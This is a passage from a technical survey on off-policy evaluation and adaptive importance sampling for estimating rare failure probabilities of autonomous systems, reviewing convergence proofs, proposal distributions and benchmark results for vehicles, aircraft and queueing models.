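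*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) replaces the multiplier Qⱼ with the difference Qᵢ − Qⱼ and subtracts a penalty for large differences. The ideal multiplier is the candidate's own error, which this difference approximates when Qⱼ is nearly right. The method, called pairwise Bellman validation, doesn't need a perfect candidate, but its basic version requires a further condition on how the Bellman step acts on the logged data.

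They tested these rules on Hopper, with 15 candidate value functions per case, and on 220 DOPE cases, each with 60 neural networks trained by fitted Q-evaluation. The table gives the mean absolute error of the selected estimate. The error is in units of return for Hopper and is a share of the range between the worst and best policy for DOPE.

| Selection rule | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DOPE |
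|---|---|---|---|
| Squared one-step gap | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |

The newer rules clearly improve on the naive score, but the DOPE figures, published in October 2026, are poor in absolute terms. The selected networks were wrong by about 0.6 on average, while someone who knew the range and reported its midpoint for every policy could never be wrong by more than 0.5. Because the three better rules give almost the same error, an even better rule may not help much. Either few of the 60 networks were accurate in the difficult cases, or all three rules failed to select the accurate ones.

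Good settings also don't carry over reliably from one problem to another. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) used pilot runs to tune fitted Q-evaluation over 24 configurations in six environments, including robot manipulation. Four different configurations came out best, depending on the environment, and the best number of rounds was 50 in three environments and 100 in the other three.

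Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Behaviour Policy Optimization*, observe that researchers who train policies on fixed records often still deploy those policies to measure performance or tune settings, which defeats the purpose of working offline. A hospital, for example, can't deploy an untested treatment rule to see how well it works.

### Applied studies

Medical studies therefore report estimates that nobody can check directly. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) compares treatment policies by weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. To guard against overestimation, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions and Clinically Aligned Rewards* (2025) first keeps the 10% of trained policies that the patient records cover best, then selects the one with the highest estimated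 value. This is a sensible way to choose a policy given the experiments above, but it does not show how accurate the estimate for that policy is.

*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) shows how far two estimators can disagree on the same records. It evaluates four decision rules for retrieving documents when a health insurer has to approve a treatment in advance. For one rule, weighted importance sampling gives an estimated value of −0.055 and fitted Q-evaluation gives −2.22. The two estimators also rank different rules first. The rule ranked first by fitted Q-evaluation has an estimated value of −0.17, although its return was positive when the researchers ran it. Differences in scaling or discounting may explain part of these gaps. The paper states that the rankings agree with those from actual runs, which may be enough for choosing a rule but is little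 help in estimating its value.

Errors can also spread to other models. *DT²* (2026) builds simulators of real systems from records and trains them to compare policies correctly. The true policy values are unavailable, so it uses estimates from fitted Q-evaluation instead. If those estimates rank the wrong policy higher, the simulator learns to do the same, so its agreement with them does not independently confirm that they are correct.

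### Failures too rare to affect an average

All of these benchmarks measure average return, which rare failures barely change. If a policy loses its entire return in one run out of 10,000, its average falls by 0.01%. The smallest error in the LSTD results above, for Hopper with only the target policy's data, was about 70 times as large as that drop.

The "true" values have the same limitation. Fu and colleagues computed theirs from at least 1,000 runs per policy, and Voloshin and colleagues from 10,000. If no run fails, 1,000 runs rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and 10,000 runs only those above about 0.03%. A car that crashes in 1.70 × 10⁻⁶ of its left turns would complete 10,000 of them without a crash about 98% of the time, and an estimator that reported zero risk would then get a perfect score.

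*A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends fitted Q-evaluation to estimate the whole distribution of returns, which could reveal a small group of very bad runs that an average conceals. If the reward is simply 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, however, the mean determines the whole distribution, so estimating the distribution adds nothing. With graded rewards, the difficulty is how the method measures error. Total variation distance would suit a safety assessment best because it limits the error in the probability of any event. But the Bellman step is not guaranteed to shrink this distance, and Hong and colleagues found that fitting with it can perform poorly. The distances that do shrink can be small even when the estimated probability of a rare failure is wrong by a large factor.

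## Does adaptive importance sampling still converge with a learned value function?

A tester with a simulator can steer it toward failures instead of relying on records that someone else collected. The best way to steer depends on the value function, which the tester is also trying to learn. If the value function is stored in a table, the tester can learn it and the steering together and still have a proof of convergence. Proving convergence with a function approximator requires different importance weights, which can make the estimates far noisier.

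### Deriving the zero-variance proposal

With a reward r(s, s′) of 1 on the step into failure and 0 otherwise, the zero-variance proposal is

q*(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) · [ r(s, s′) + V(s′) ] / V(s).

By the Bellman equation, the numerators for all possible next states add up to V(s), so the new probabilities add up to 1. A safe ending has a reward and a value of zero, so it never occurs under this proposal. The importance weight of one step is

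p/q* = V(s) / [ r(s, s′) + V(s′) ].

For a run that passes through s₀, s₁, …, s_k and then fails, the product of the weights is

V(s₀)/V(s₁) · V(s₁)/V(s₂) · … · V(s_k)/1 = V(s₀).

This is why one run gives the exact failure probability. A single bootstrapped update is also exact, because the weighted target (p/q*) · [ r + V(s′) ] equals V(s) for every next state s′ that can be sampled. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, 2009) proves a version with actions and discounting for nonnegative rewards.

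Adaptive methods start from a guess at the value function V, build a proposal from it, simulate, and use the results to improve the guess. *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (2018) traces the idea to simulations of particle transport, where researchers proved that the estimates converge exponentially fast for both discrete and continuous states. The discrete version works in batches, simulating many complete runs from every state before each change to the proposal, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states.

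### Learning the values and the proposal together

Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja (2006), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation*, replaced the batches with an update after every transition. Their algorithm stores one table of values and another of proposal probabilities. When the simulation moves from s to s′, it makes two changes:

V(s) ← (1 − a) · V(s) + a · [ p(s′ | s)/q(s′ | s) ] · [ r + V(s′) ]

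q(s′ | s) ← max( p(s′ | s) · [ r + V(s′) ] / V(s), δ )

It then rescales the proposal probabilities from s so that they add up to 1. When a run ends, the simulation restarts from a random state, chosen so that every state has some chance of being visited.

The small floor δ keeps the importance weights bounded. Without it, the proposal would also rarely visit a state whose estimate had wrongly fallen close to zero, so the error would seldom be corrected. However, the floor stops the algorithm from quite reaching the zero-variance proposal. With δ = 0.001 in the three-state chain of *clear*, *close* and *very close*, about one step in a thousand would still end the run safely.

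Ahamed and colleagues prove that the values converge to the true ones with probability 1, and the proposal to the floored version of the ideal one, if the step sizes a add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The proof starts from the average of the weighted target over next states drawn from q:

Σ q(s′ | s) · [ p(s′ | s)/q(s′ | s) ] · [ r + V(s′) ] = Σ p(s′ | s) · [ r + V(s′) ].

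On average, the proposal cancels and each update is an ordinary Bellman step under the nominal distribution, however good or bad the proposal is. The proposal affects only the random noise around that average, and the floor limits that noise.

The Bellman step is also a contraction if we divide the error in each state by T(s), the expected number of steps left in the run. Since T(s) is 1 plus the average of T over the next states, a Bellman step multiplies the largest of these ratios by at most 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the largest T(s). In the three-state chain every T(s) is 2, which gives the factor of one half found earlier. Ahamed and colleagues use an eigenvector of the transition matrix in place of T and also get a contraction.

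The last step of the proof uses a general theorem from Tsitsiklis (1994), *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, for algorithms that update one entry at a time. (In a 2008 erratum, Tsitsiklis corrected the proof of a lemma that Ahamed and colleagues cite for the contraction, but the lemma stands.) The general theorem requires the algorithm to update every entry infinitely often, with step sizes that add up to infinity for each entry separately. Ahamed and colleagues list only the overall step-size conditions in their theorem and do not state that every state must be revisited. Their algorithm meets this requirement through the random restarts and the floor, which together keep every state within reach. For a second theorem, with a constant step size, they explicitly check that every state keeps a positive share of the visits. A tester who leaves out the restarts or the floor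 can't rely on either theorem.

### How well the table works

Ahamed and colleagues tested the algorithm on queues, where they knew the exact answers. In one test, the probability that two queues in series reach a total of 25 customers before both empty is 2.87 × 10⁻²⁵. With constant step sizes from 0.2 to 0.9, the average of 200 runs of 300,000 transitions each matched this figure to three digits. With a limit of 12 customers, where the probability is 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹, the algorithm took half a second. The batch method and a basic cross-entropy method, both starting from the nominal distribution, had not converged after two hours. Given a good initial proposal, the batch method did well and was faster than the algorithm at the smaller limits.

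Even with the value function stored in a table, the wrong step size gave wrong estimates with narrow confidence intervals. A step size of 0.1 produced an estimate of 4.15 × 10⁻²⁵ with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.025 × 10⁻²⁵, because the initial values still influenced it. A schedule that started at 0.98 and later decreased gave (2.13 ± 0.11) × 10⁻²⁵, about a quarter too low. Ahamed and colleagues explain that a large step size lets the latest target almost replace the old estimate. Most targets are then too small, and an occasional transition with a very large weight makes up the difference. Neither interval contains the true value, but an evaluator who did not know that value would have had no reason to distrust them.

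The ideal proposal also depends on the quantity the tester wants. For the expected time until a failure, the states far from failure have the highest values, so the ideal proposal favors transitions away from failure. In a network of five queues with a limit of 5 customers, the simulation took about 2,400 transitions to reach the limit under the nominal distribution, about 28 after learning the probability of an overflow, and about 13.6 million after learning the expected time to one. Ahamed and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the overflow probability per busy cycle, the period from an arrival at an empty network until the network empties or overflows. Dividing the average cycle length by this probability gives the expected time.

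With a limit of 50 customers, the same network has about 3.2 million states, too many for their implementation of the method. They proposed function approximation as a possible remedy and left it to a later paper.

### Accelerated Policy Evaluation

Xu and colleagues call their extension of this algorithm Accelerated Policy Evaluation. The tester alters only the simulator's random disturbances, such as the other driver's actions, so the one-step weight is a ratio of disturbance probabilities. The two update rules stay the same.

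Xu and colleagues' tabular theorem has the same step-size conditions, and they say that its proof directly follows Ahamed and colleagues' proof. The theorem has no condition requiring restarts or repeated visits to every state. It also states that the proposal converges to the zero-variance one, but the floor in their update rule lets it reach only the floored version. Both problems are easy to repair. States that the system can't reach from the starting state don't affect the failure probability there, and the floor ensures that the proposal can reach all the others.

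In the small grid world with hazards, the method estimated the failure probabilities from three starting positions as 3.90, 3.94 and 3.94 × 10⁻³, compared with 3.99, 3.93 and 4.00 × 10⁻³ from plain simulation. It used 8,884 simulated steps, while plain simulation used 78,300. Xu and colleagues stopped when an estimate had moved by less than 1% over 2,000 steps, but an estimate can settle on a wrong value. Episodes averaged about 16 steps under the learned proposal and about 4 under plain simulation, so the proposal also changed how often the simulation visited each state, which does no harm when the value function is stored as a table.

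The scaled version replaces the two tables with a Gaussian process, which fits the values to the weighted targets, and a *normalising flow*, which generates the disturbances. A normalising flow is a neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution. After an episode that ends in failure, the tester trains the flow toward the tilted distribution and spreads credit for the failure back over the earlier steps. Xu and colleagues start from a wider distribution than the nominal one when failures are very rare, and they stop training the flow once it produces enough failures. Their update for the flow has no floor, so the weights have no limit. They give no convergence theorem for this version.

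### A correct target with the wrong weighting

The tabular proof fails here because the one-step weight corrects for where a transition goes, but not for how often the simulation visits the state where it starts. With a table, each entry depends only on the average of its own targets, so the number of visits affects only how fast the entry converges. With an approximator, the number of visits also determines how much weight each state gets in the fit. The scaled method therefore fits targets that are right on average, but weights them by how often the proposal visits each state rather than how often the system does. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's guarantee for linear approximators does not cover this mismatch.

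The ideal proposal can make the mismatch very large. By the same cancellation as above, a path from s₀ to s has weight V(s₀)/V(s), so it is V(s)/V(s₀) times as likely as under the nominal distribution. The expected number of visits to s changes by the same factor. In the three-state chain, expected visits to *very close* rise from 1/6 to 7/6 per run, while those to *clear* stay at 7/6. In the left turn with a crash probability of 1.70 × 10⁻⁶, states in which a crash is certain are visited about 590,000 times as often as under the nominal distribution.

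A mismatch can cause divergence even when a much larger one does not. In the earlier example with states A and B, where each step in B has a crash probability of 10⁻⁵, the true values of A and B are equal and the ideal proposal doesn't change how often they are visited. Under that proposal, 1% of the steps in B crash, so a run spends 100 steps there on average. If a half-trained proposal crashes on 5% of the steps instead, runs spend an average of only 20 steps in B. Convergence needs 25, so repeated fitting makes the estimates grow by about 0.25% per round.

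The values and the proposal also influence each other in a way that the tabular proof rules out. A poor proposal in the tabular case adds noise but does not change the limit. When the values are approximated, their errors change the proposal, which changes the weighting and therefore the values that the fit settles on. Even if the process converges, its limit may depend on how the proposal developed.

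The method lacks a convergence proof, but that doesn't mean it diverges in practice. Xu and colleagues report no divergence. A Gaussian process can closely match the targets at its stored points, so it behaves more like a table than the one-parameter model of A and B does. Without a proof, experiments are needed to show how well the method works.

### Results against known failure rates

Xu and colleagues tested the scaled method on two versions of the left turn and on LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad while random disturbances alter its controls. The spacecraft fails if it crashes, flies too far from the pad or exceeds the time limit. They compared the method with two others that divide the continuous variables into intervals, and with plain simulation. The table gives the mean estimate over five random seeds (the true rate plus the reported bias), followed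 by the reported standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | Left turn (× 10⁻²) | Rare left turn (× 10⁻⁶) | LunarLander (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 6.34 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| Scaled method | 6.27 (6.27) | 2.78 (2.88) | 1.28 (1.28) |
| Discretised version | 5.59 (0.47) | 2,449 (149) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Discretised cross-entropy | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.13 (0.07) |
| Plain simulation | 6.57 (6.57) | 0.00 (0.00) | 1.38 (0.42) |

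On the rare left turn, both discretised methods were useless, and plain simulation returned zero, as expected with so few episodes. Only the scaled method got the order of magnitude right. It used about 1,000 episodes, and by the end, 75% of the episodes sampled from its proposal contained crashes.

Its accuracy is harder to judge. The bias was 1.08 × 10⁻⁶, or 64% of the true crash rate, and the standard deviation was 2.88 × 10⁻⁶. Taken at face value, these figures give a root-mean-square error of about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ for a single run, which is 1.8 times the crash rate. A method that always reported zero would have a smaller error of 1.70 × 10⁻⁶. Root-mean-square error is therefore a poor way to compare estimators of rare failures, and Xu and colleagues rightly warn that the baselines with the smallest variance gave dangerously low estimates.

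The standard deviations themselves may be wrong. In three cells of the table, the standard deviation equals the mean estimate to the last digit. Xu and colleagues also write that their method varied less than plain simulation on LunarLander and less than the discretised version on the first left turn, but their figures show the opposite. Failing to subtract the mean when calculating the standard deviations would explain both the matching values and the contradiction. If the same error affected the rare left turn, the real standard deviation there was about 0.75 × 10⁻⁶. The five runs would then agree fairly well, but on a crash rate about 60% too high, and chance would not easily explain the difference.

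Estimating a failure this rare to within a factor of two from 1,000 episodes is a good result. But five runs at one intersection provide little evidence about a system whose true failure rate nobody knows. The workshop version, *Accelerated Policy Evaluation with Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2021), adds an intersection with a crash probability of about 0.001. The learned proposal there produced crashes at 90 times the true rate, and the estimates varied less than those from plain simulation.

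### Weighting the whole path

Before Xu and colleagues published their method, Frank, Mannor and Precup had proved convergence for linear approximators in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2008). They consider a simulator in which a rare event, such as a broken network link, happens at each step with a known probability ε, whatever the agent does. The tester can change only this probability, to ε̂. The one-step weight w is ε/ε̂ if the event happens and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it does not. The algorithm moves ε̂ toward the share of the total value that comes from rare events.

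Adjusting a single probability generally can't produce the zero-variance proposal, but it can work nearly as well. On random chains with ten normal states and ε = 0.001, the tabular version of this method was nearly as accurate as Ahamed and colleagues' algorithm, which controls every transition.

For linear features, Frank and colleagues require ε to be the same in every state and use a single ε̂. They also multiply each update by the product of all the weights since the start of the run:

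c_t = w₀ · w₁ · … · w_{t−1}.

This product is the probability of the path so far under the nominal distribution, divided by its probability under the proposal. It therefore corrects for how often each state is visited as well as for the transitions. If the simulation visits a state ten times too often under the proposal, those visits have an average weight of one tenth. The expected update is then the same as in ordinary temporal-difference learning on the system's own trajectories, which converges with a linear approximator. Frank gives the full proof that the two expected updates are equal, but the proof does not bound their variance.

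The variance can be very large. In one experiment, Frank and colleagues simulated a telecommunications network for ten years at a time. They put the probability of a link failure at 0.00896 per day, and their algorithm raised it to 0.155. The mean square of one day's weight is then

ε²/ε̂ + (1 − ε)²/(1 − ε̂) ≈ 1.163.

After 100 days the product c still has a mean of 1, but its mean square is about 3.6 million, so a few runs with huge weights determine the result. The theorem assumes "standard stochastic approximation conditions", which normally include a limit on the noise, and the noise from these weights may exceed that limit over long runs.

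Frank and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest leaving out c when normal states and rare-event states share no features, since errors in one group then can't distort the fit in the other. However, changing ε̂ also changes how visits are distributed among the normal states. In the earlier example, A and B are both normal states, and raising the crash probability to 4% per step would shorten the stay in B enough to make the estimates diverge. Without c, the expected updates are no longer equal, so leaving it out would need a separate proof.

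In the network experiment by Frank and colleagues, adaptive importance sampling with 271 features converged much faster than ordinary learning, and both methods reached the same value in longer runs. But they chose a setting that fits the values to complete returns without bootstrapping, which is one of the three ingredients of the deadly triad. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method converges when all three are present.

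Full weights have another drawback for safety assessment. They restore the system's own visiting frequencies, so dangerous states that it rarely visits have almost no influence on the fit.

The noise in the full weights shrinks as the proposal improves. Under the zero-variance proposal, every path to a given state s has the same weight, V(s₀)/V(s). A flexible proposal like the normalising flow could come closer to the zero-variance proposal than a single adjustable probability could, but Xu and colleagues use only one-step weights with their flow. A tester who calculates the full weight of every run can also average the weighted outcomes directly, which gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the fitted values.

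## What survives when the network only chooses what to simulate?

Weighting every complete run by its exact probability ratio keeps the estimate unbiased, however bad the network behind the proposal is. This holds even if the tester retrains the network between batches, because the proposal for each new batch depends only on earlier runs. Whatever those runs were, the new batch's estimate has the correct expected value, and so does the mean of all batches.

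The tester must choose the number of runs in advance. The other condition is that the proposal can produce every real failure. This is easy to meet, since a Gaussian proposal gives every disturbance a nonzero probability, but that probability can be so small that no practical test will include the failure.

### Half the truth with a small error bar

In the earlier example with two crash routes, an unbiased estimate was nearly always half the true value. A variant with less extreme numbers shows how the error bar misleads the tester. Suppose a car crashes in 2 × 10⁻⁵ of its runs, with half of the crashes caused by braking too late and half by steering too late. A trained proposal produces a braking crash in half of all runs and a steering crash in one run in a million. A braking crash has a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, and a steering crash 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁶ = 10.

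In 99 out of 100 tests of 10,000 runs each, no steering crash occurs, and the tester reports a crash probability of about 10⁻⁵, half the true value, with a standard error of 1%. The remaining tests nearly always contain one steering crash, which adds 10/10,000 = 10⁻³ to the estimate and makes it about 50 times too high.

The true variance per run is about 10⁻⁶ × 10² = 10⁻⁴, five times that of plain simulation. In the data from a typical test, however, the proposal would look at least 100,000 times better than plain simulation. Repeating the test would help little, because there is a 90% chance that all ten of ten repeats would miss the steering crashes and agree closely with one another. A tester who runs simulations until the standard error falls to 10% would stop after about 100 runs.

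Glasserman and Wang published counterexamples of this kind in 1997. The usual advice was to shift the proposal toward the most likely way to fail. In their examples a system can fail in more than one way, and this shift can produce an estimate whose variance grows as failures become rarer, or is even infinite.

In a simple case, a system has one disturbance Z with a standard normal distribution and fails if Z is above 4 or below −4.5. The lower region accounts for only about 10% of failures. Moving the mean of the proposal to 4 makes half of all runs fail, but the chance of a run landing below −4.5 drops to about 10⁻¹⁷. The estimate's variance is then about 8 × 10¹⁰ times that of plain simulation. Any feasible test, however, would give a steady estimate that is 10% too low. To remedy this, Glasserman and Wang gave the less likely ways to fail explicit weight in the proposal.

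### Mixing in the nominal distribution

A common safeguard, *defensive importance sampling*, draws a share η of the runs from the nominal distribution p and the rest from q. Each run's weight is then p/(ηp + (1 − η)q), which can't exceed 1/η, so for rare failures the variance is at most about 1/η times that of plain simulation. The table shows the effect on the car example with 10,000 runs.

| Share of nominal runs | Weight of a steering crash | Variance relative to plain simulation | Chance of seeing a steering crash |
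|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5.0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 5.4% |
| All | 1 | 1 | 9.5% |

The nominal runs bound the variance, but they find steering crashes no faster than plain simulation, which the tester abandoned as too slow.

Adding a second proposal aimed at steering crashes works much better. Suppose it produces them in half its runs, and the tester splits the runs evenly between the two proposals. If the tester divides p by the average of the two proposals' probabilities, both kinds of crash have a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the standard error is 1% of the right answer. But someone has to know that steering crashes exist, or train the proposals in a way that finds them.

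The cap on the weights also depends on when the mixing happens. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) points out that limiting the ratio at each step does not limit the product over a whole run. With a 10% nominal share at every step, each ratio is at most 10, but the product over 100 steps is bounded only by 10¹⁰⁰. If the tester instead decides once per run, with a 10% chance, to use the nominal distribution throughout, the weight for the whole run is at most 10.

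Step-by-step mixing can still work on simple problems. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) mixed a learned failure policy with the nominal disturbances at each step. They tested this on a runway example where a formula gives the exact failure probability, 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Ten million samples gave an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Plain simulation would need about 2 × 10¹³ runs for the same precision.

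### How many runs a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved in 2018 that importance sampling needs about e^D samples for an accurate estimate, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the proposal. For a failure probability, the target is the distribution of failing runs.

Their result requires the logarithm of the probability ratio to stay near its average, D. In the car example, D is 6.6, but the logarithm is 0 for braking crashes and 13.1 for steering crashes. This value of D suggests about 700 runs, but a tester needs about three million for a 95% chance of seeing even one steering crash. Chatterjee and Diaconis also showed that waiting for the estimated variance to become small is an unreliable check, because the estimate is likely to be small at some sample size even if the proposal is very poor.

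When a system runs over many steps, the divergences at each step add up. An average divergence of 0.1 per step requires about 22,000 runs at a horizon of 100 steps and almost 500 million at 200.

The cross-entropy method tries to minimise this same divergence. From N runs with weights w and failure indicators f, it chooses the proposal parameters θ that maximise

(1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) log q_θ(xᵢ).

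With unlimited data, a proposal that nearly excluded steering crashes would score very low, because log q_θ would be strongly negative for them. But if the sample contains no steering crashes, the sum has no term for them, and each update can make the proposal even less likely to generate them. The method's lower intermediate thresholds help only if some of the near misses they admit lead toward steering crashes.

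### Ten repeats that agree on half the truth

Corso and colleagues tested their methods on an inverted pendulum that random torques can push over to the left or right. The failure probability was 2.53 × 10⁻⁵ when the torques came from a short list of values and 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ when they varied continuously. They gave each method 50,000 simulated runs and repeated each experiment ten times. Their policy-gradient method trains the proposal on the outcomes of complete runs, while their value-based method trains it through a learned failure probability. Each cell gives the average relative error with its sign, then the average size of the error.

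| Method | Discrete, 1 proposal | Discrete, 2 | Discrete, 4 | Continuous, 1 proposal | Continuous, 2 | Continuous, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.51 / 0.51 | −0.62 / 0.62 | −0.50 / 0.52 | −0.52 / 0.52 | −0.25 / 0.25 | −0.05 / 0.34 |
| Policy gradient | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.11 / 0.11 | −0.51 / 0.51 | −0.04 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.14 |
| Value-based | −0.30 / 0.43 | 0.06 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.37 | −0.56 / 0.56 | −0.19 / 0.30 | −0.20 / 0.34 |

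On the continuous task, the policy-gradient method with one proposal gave an estimate of about half the true rate, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 over the ten repeats. It had found the falls to one side and missed the others, much like the typical test in the car example. With two proposals, each specialised in one side and the bias almost disappeared. Corso and colleagues made them specialise by assigning each run to the proposal most likely to have produced it and training each proposal only on its own runs.

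The value-based method gained less from additional proposals. Each of the two proposals tended to cover both sides, which the researchers think happened because this method also trains on stored older runs. Plain simulation had an average error of about 100%, as expected when 50,000 runs produce about one failure.

Defensive sampling did not help overall. It increased the average error in seven of twelve settings and left the error of the single policy-gradient proposal on the continuous task at 0.50. Corso and colleagues suggest that the nominal runs never produced a failure and so added nothing to the estimate.

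They also tried to steady the policy-gradient training with a second network that predicts the average weighted outcome from each state. This made the estimates much worse. The average error rose from 0.22 to 0.88 with one proposal on the discrete task, and from 0.10 to 0.93 with two on the continuous task. The values the network had to learn were smaller than the failure rate, and the researchers suspect that it could not represent such small numbers well. An error of 0.001, negligible in most uses of a neural network, is fifty times as large as 2 × 10⁻⁵. In early trials, both of their methods failed when the proposal had to control many disturbances at each step.

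The reference values for these errors have a standard error of 9–10%, because they come from five million plain runs with only about 100 failures on the continuous task and about 127 on the discrete one. The experiment clearly shows the missing half, but a bias of 0.11 could come from either the method or the reference.

An estimate can also be far too low when the proposal produces the right kind of failure, but in ways that are very unlikely under the nominal distribution. Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated an automatic braking system whose obstacle detector sometimes misses the car in front. With a simple hand-made proposal, 77 of 100 runs ended in a crash, and the estimated crash probability was 2.64 × 10⁻⁴⁸, with a standard error of 18%. Ten times as many runs raised the estimate to 4.75 × 10⁻⁴⁴, about 18,000 times higher. A trained proposal produced fewer crashes, 52 in 100 runs, but gave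 an estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. Its crashes were far more probable under the nominal distribution, so they accounted for much more of the true risk. This estimate still has a standard error of 76%, and the probability is too small to check by plain simulation.

### Training that covers more failures

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) changed how the proposal is trained. The method keeps a set of runs that gradually comes to resemble real failures. It samples a new run from the current proposal and replaces an old one with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ and w are the new and old runs' importance weights, each multiplied by a smoothed measure of how close the run came to failure. It then fits the proposal to the updated set. The weights affect only which runs stay in the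 set, so a few huge weights do not dominate the training step.

The table gives the average relative error in ten trials of 50,000 runs.

| System | Steps × disturbances per step | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 × 1 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.41 | −0.04 |
| Car and pedestrian | 100 × 5 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | −0.22 | −0.26 | −0.02 |
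| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 × 1 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.30 | −0.18 | −0.91 | −0.05 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 200 × 6 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.39 | 0.63 | −0.91 | 0.06 |

Ten trials give only a rough measure of bias. Plain simulation is unbiased, yet its average error here ranges from −0.39 to 0.39. The new method's results varied much less between trials, and its average error was 6% to 18% in magnitude, so the improvement is real. The new method needed only one proposal for the pendulum, because that proposal pushes the pendulum toward whichever side it already leans. On both aircraft problems, the older policy-gradient method's estimates were about a tenth of the true risk.

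Another way to find more failures is to learn from weaker systems. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) evaluated a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for a network to learn when it would fall. They therefore trained the network on failures from earlier stages of the agent's training to predict f(x), the chance of failure from each starting condition x. Their tester controls only x, and everything after the start stays random, so no proposal distribution q(x) can remove all the variance in the estimated failure rate. If p(x) is the original distribution of starting conditions, the variance depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x).

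On the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of producing an estimate within a factor of three of the truth. Plain simulation needed 510,000, so the reduction was 34-fold. On a driving task, the method needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000, a 14-fold reduction. Uesato and colleagues checked these results against reference values from millions of episodes of plain simulation.

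They acknowledge that if the network underestimates the risk from some starting conditions, a limited test will often give too low an estimate. As a safeguard, they suggest running plain simulation in parallel and using its result if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the computation. However, 10,000 plain runs in the car example would produce an average of 0.2 crashes, so the tester would almost always keep the estimate that misses half the risk.

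*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) moves simulated cases gradually from normal operation to failure, through a series of distributions that put increasing weight on failure. It multiplies the estimated ratios between neighbouring distributions to estimate the probability of failure. At each stage, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a distribution by small random moves, spreads the cases out. A normalising flow reshapes the space so that neighbouring distributions overlap more.

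On six problems with failure probabilities from about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, the root-mean-square error over ten trials was between 7% and 48%. Plain simulation with the same budget had errors of 29% to 109%. In one problem, a controller formally proven safe for a stationary start had a failure rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ when the initial velocity varied slightly. The failure region in that problem had an irregular shape, and adaptive multilevel splitting, a rival ladder method, had an error of 74%, compared with 49% for plain simulation.

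In the theory behind neural bridge sampling, the relative mean-square error is at most 2KD/N, where K is the number of rungs, N is the number of cases and D measures how poorly neighbouring distributions overlap. But this bound assumes that N is large and that the chains have explored each distribution thoroughly. If no case has reached a separate failure region, the overlap estimated from the cases may still look adequate.

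### Faster tests of automated vehicles

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies exact run weights to traffic. The network sets only the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes an adversarial manoeuvre at a critical moment. At other moments all vehicles behave naturally and the step has a weight of 1, so the mismatch does not build up over the whole drive. The researchers also train the network only on critical moments, which in a 400-metre highway test meant skipping 99.78% of the steps.

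The natural crash rate in that test was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per episode, and the trained traffic raised it to 3.21 × 10⁻³. It took an average of 91,000 episodes to reach a 90% confidence interval of ±30%, instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. The weighted crash rate agreed with a plain simulation of 234 million episodes. But that simulation contains about 37 crashes, too few to rule out that the trained traffic misses some less common kinds of crash.

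In one version of the training, the network learned from data collected using its own current proposal. The share of crashes rose steadily, but the weighted estimate came out too low. Feng and colleagues explain that the best training data come largely from events that the current proposal makes unlikely. They therefore collected the data with a separate, fixed policy.

They also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The estimates reached the ±30% target after 156 and 117 tests. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each track, which is too many to run as a check on the estimates. The proposal in the car example would also reach ±30% within a few dozen runs, even though its estimate would miss half the risk.

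### Replacing some of the simulations

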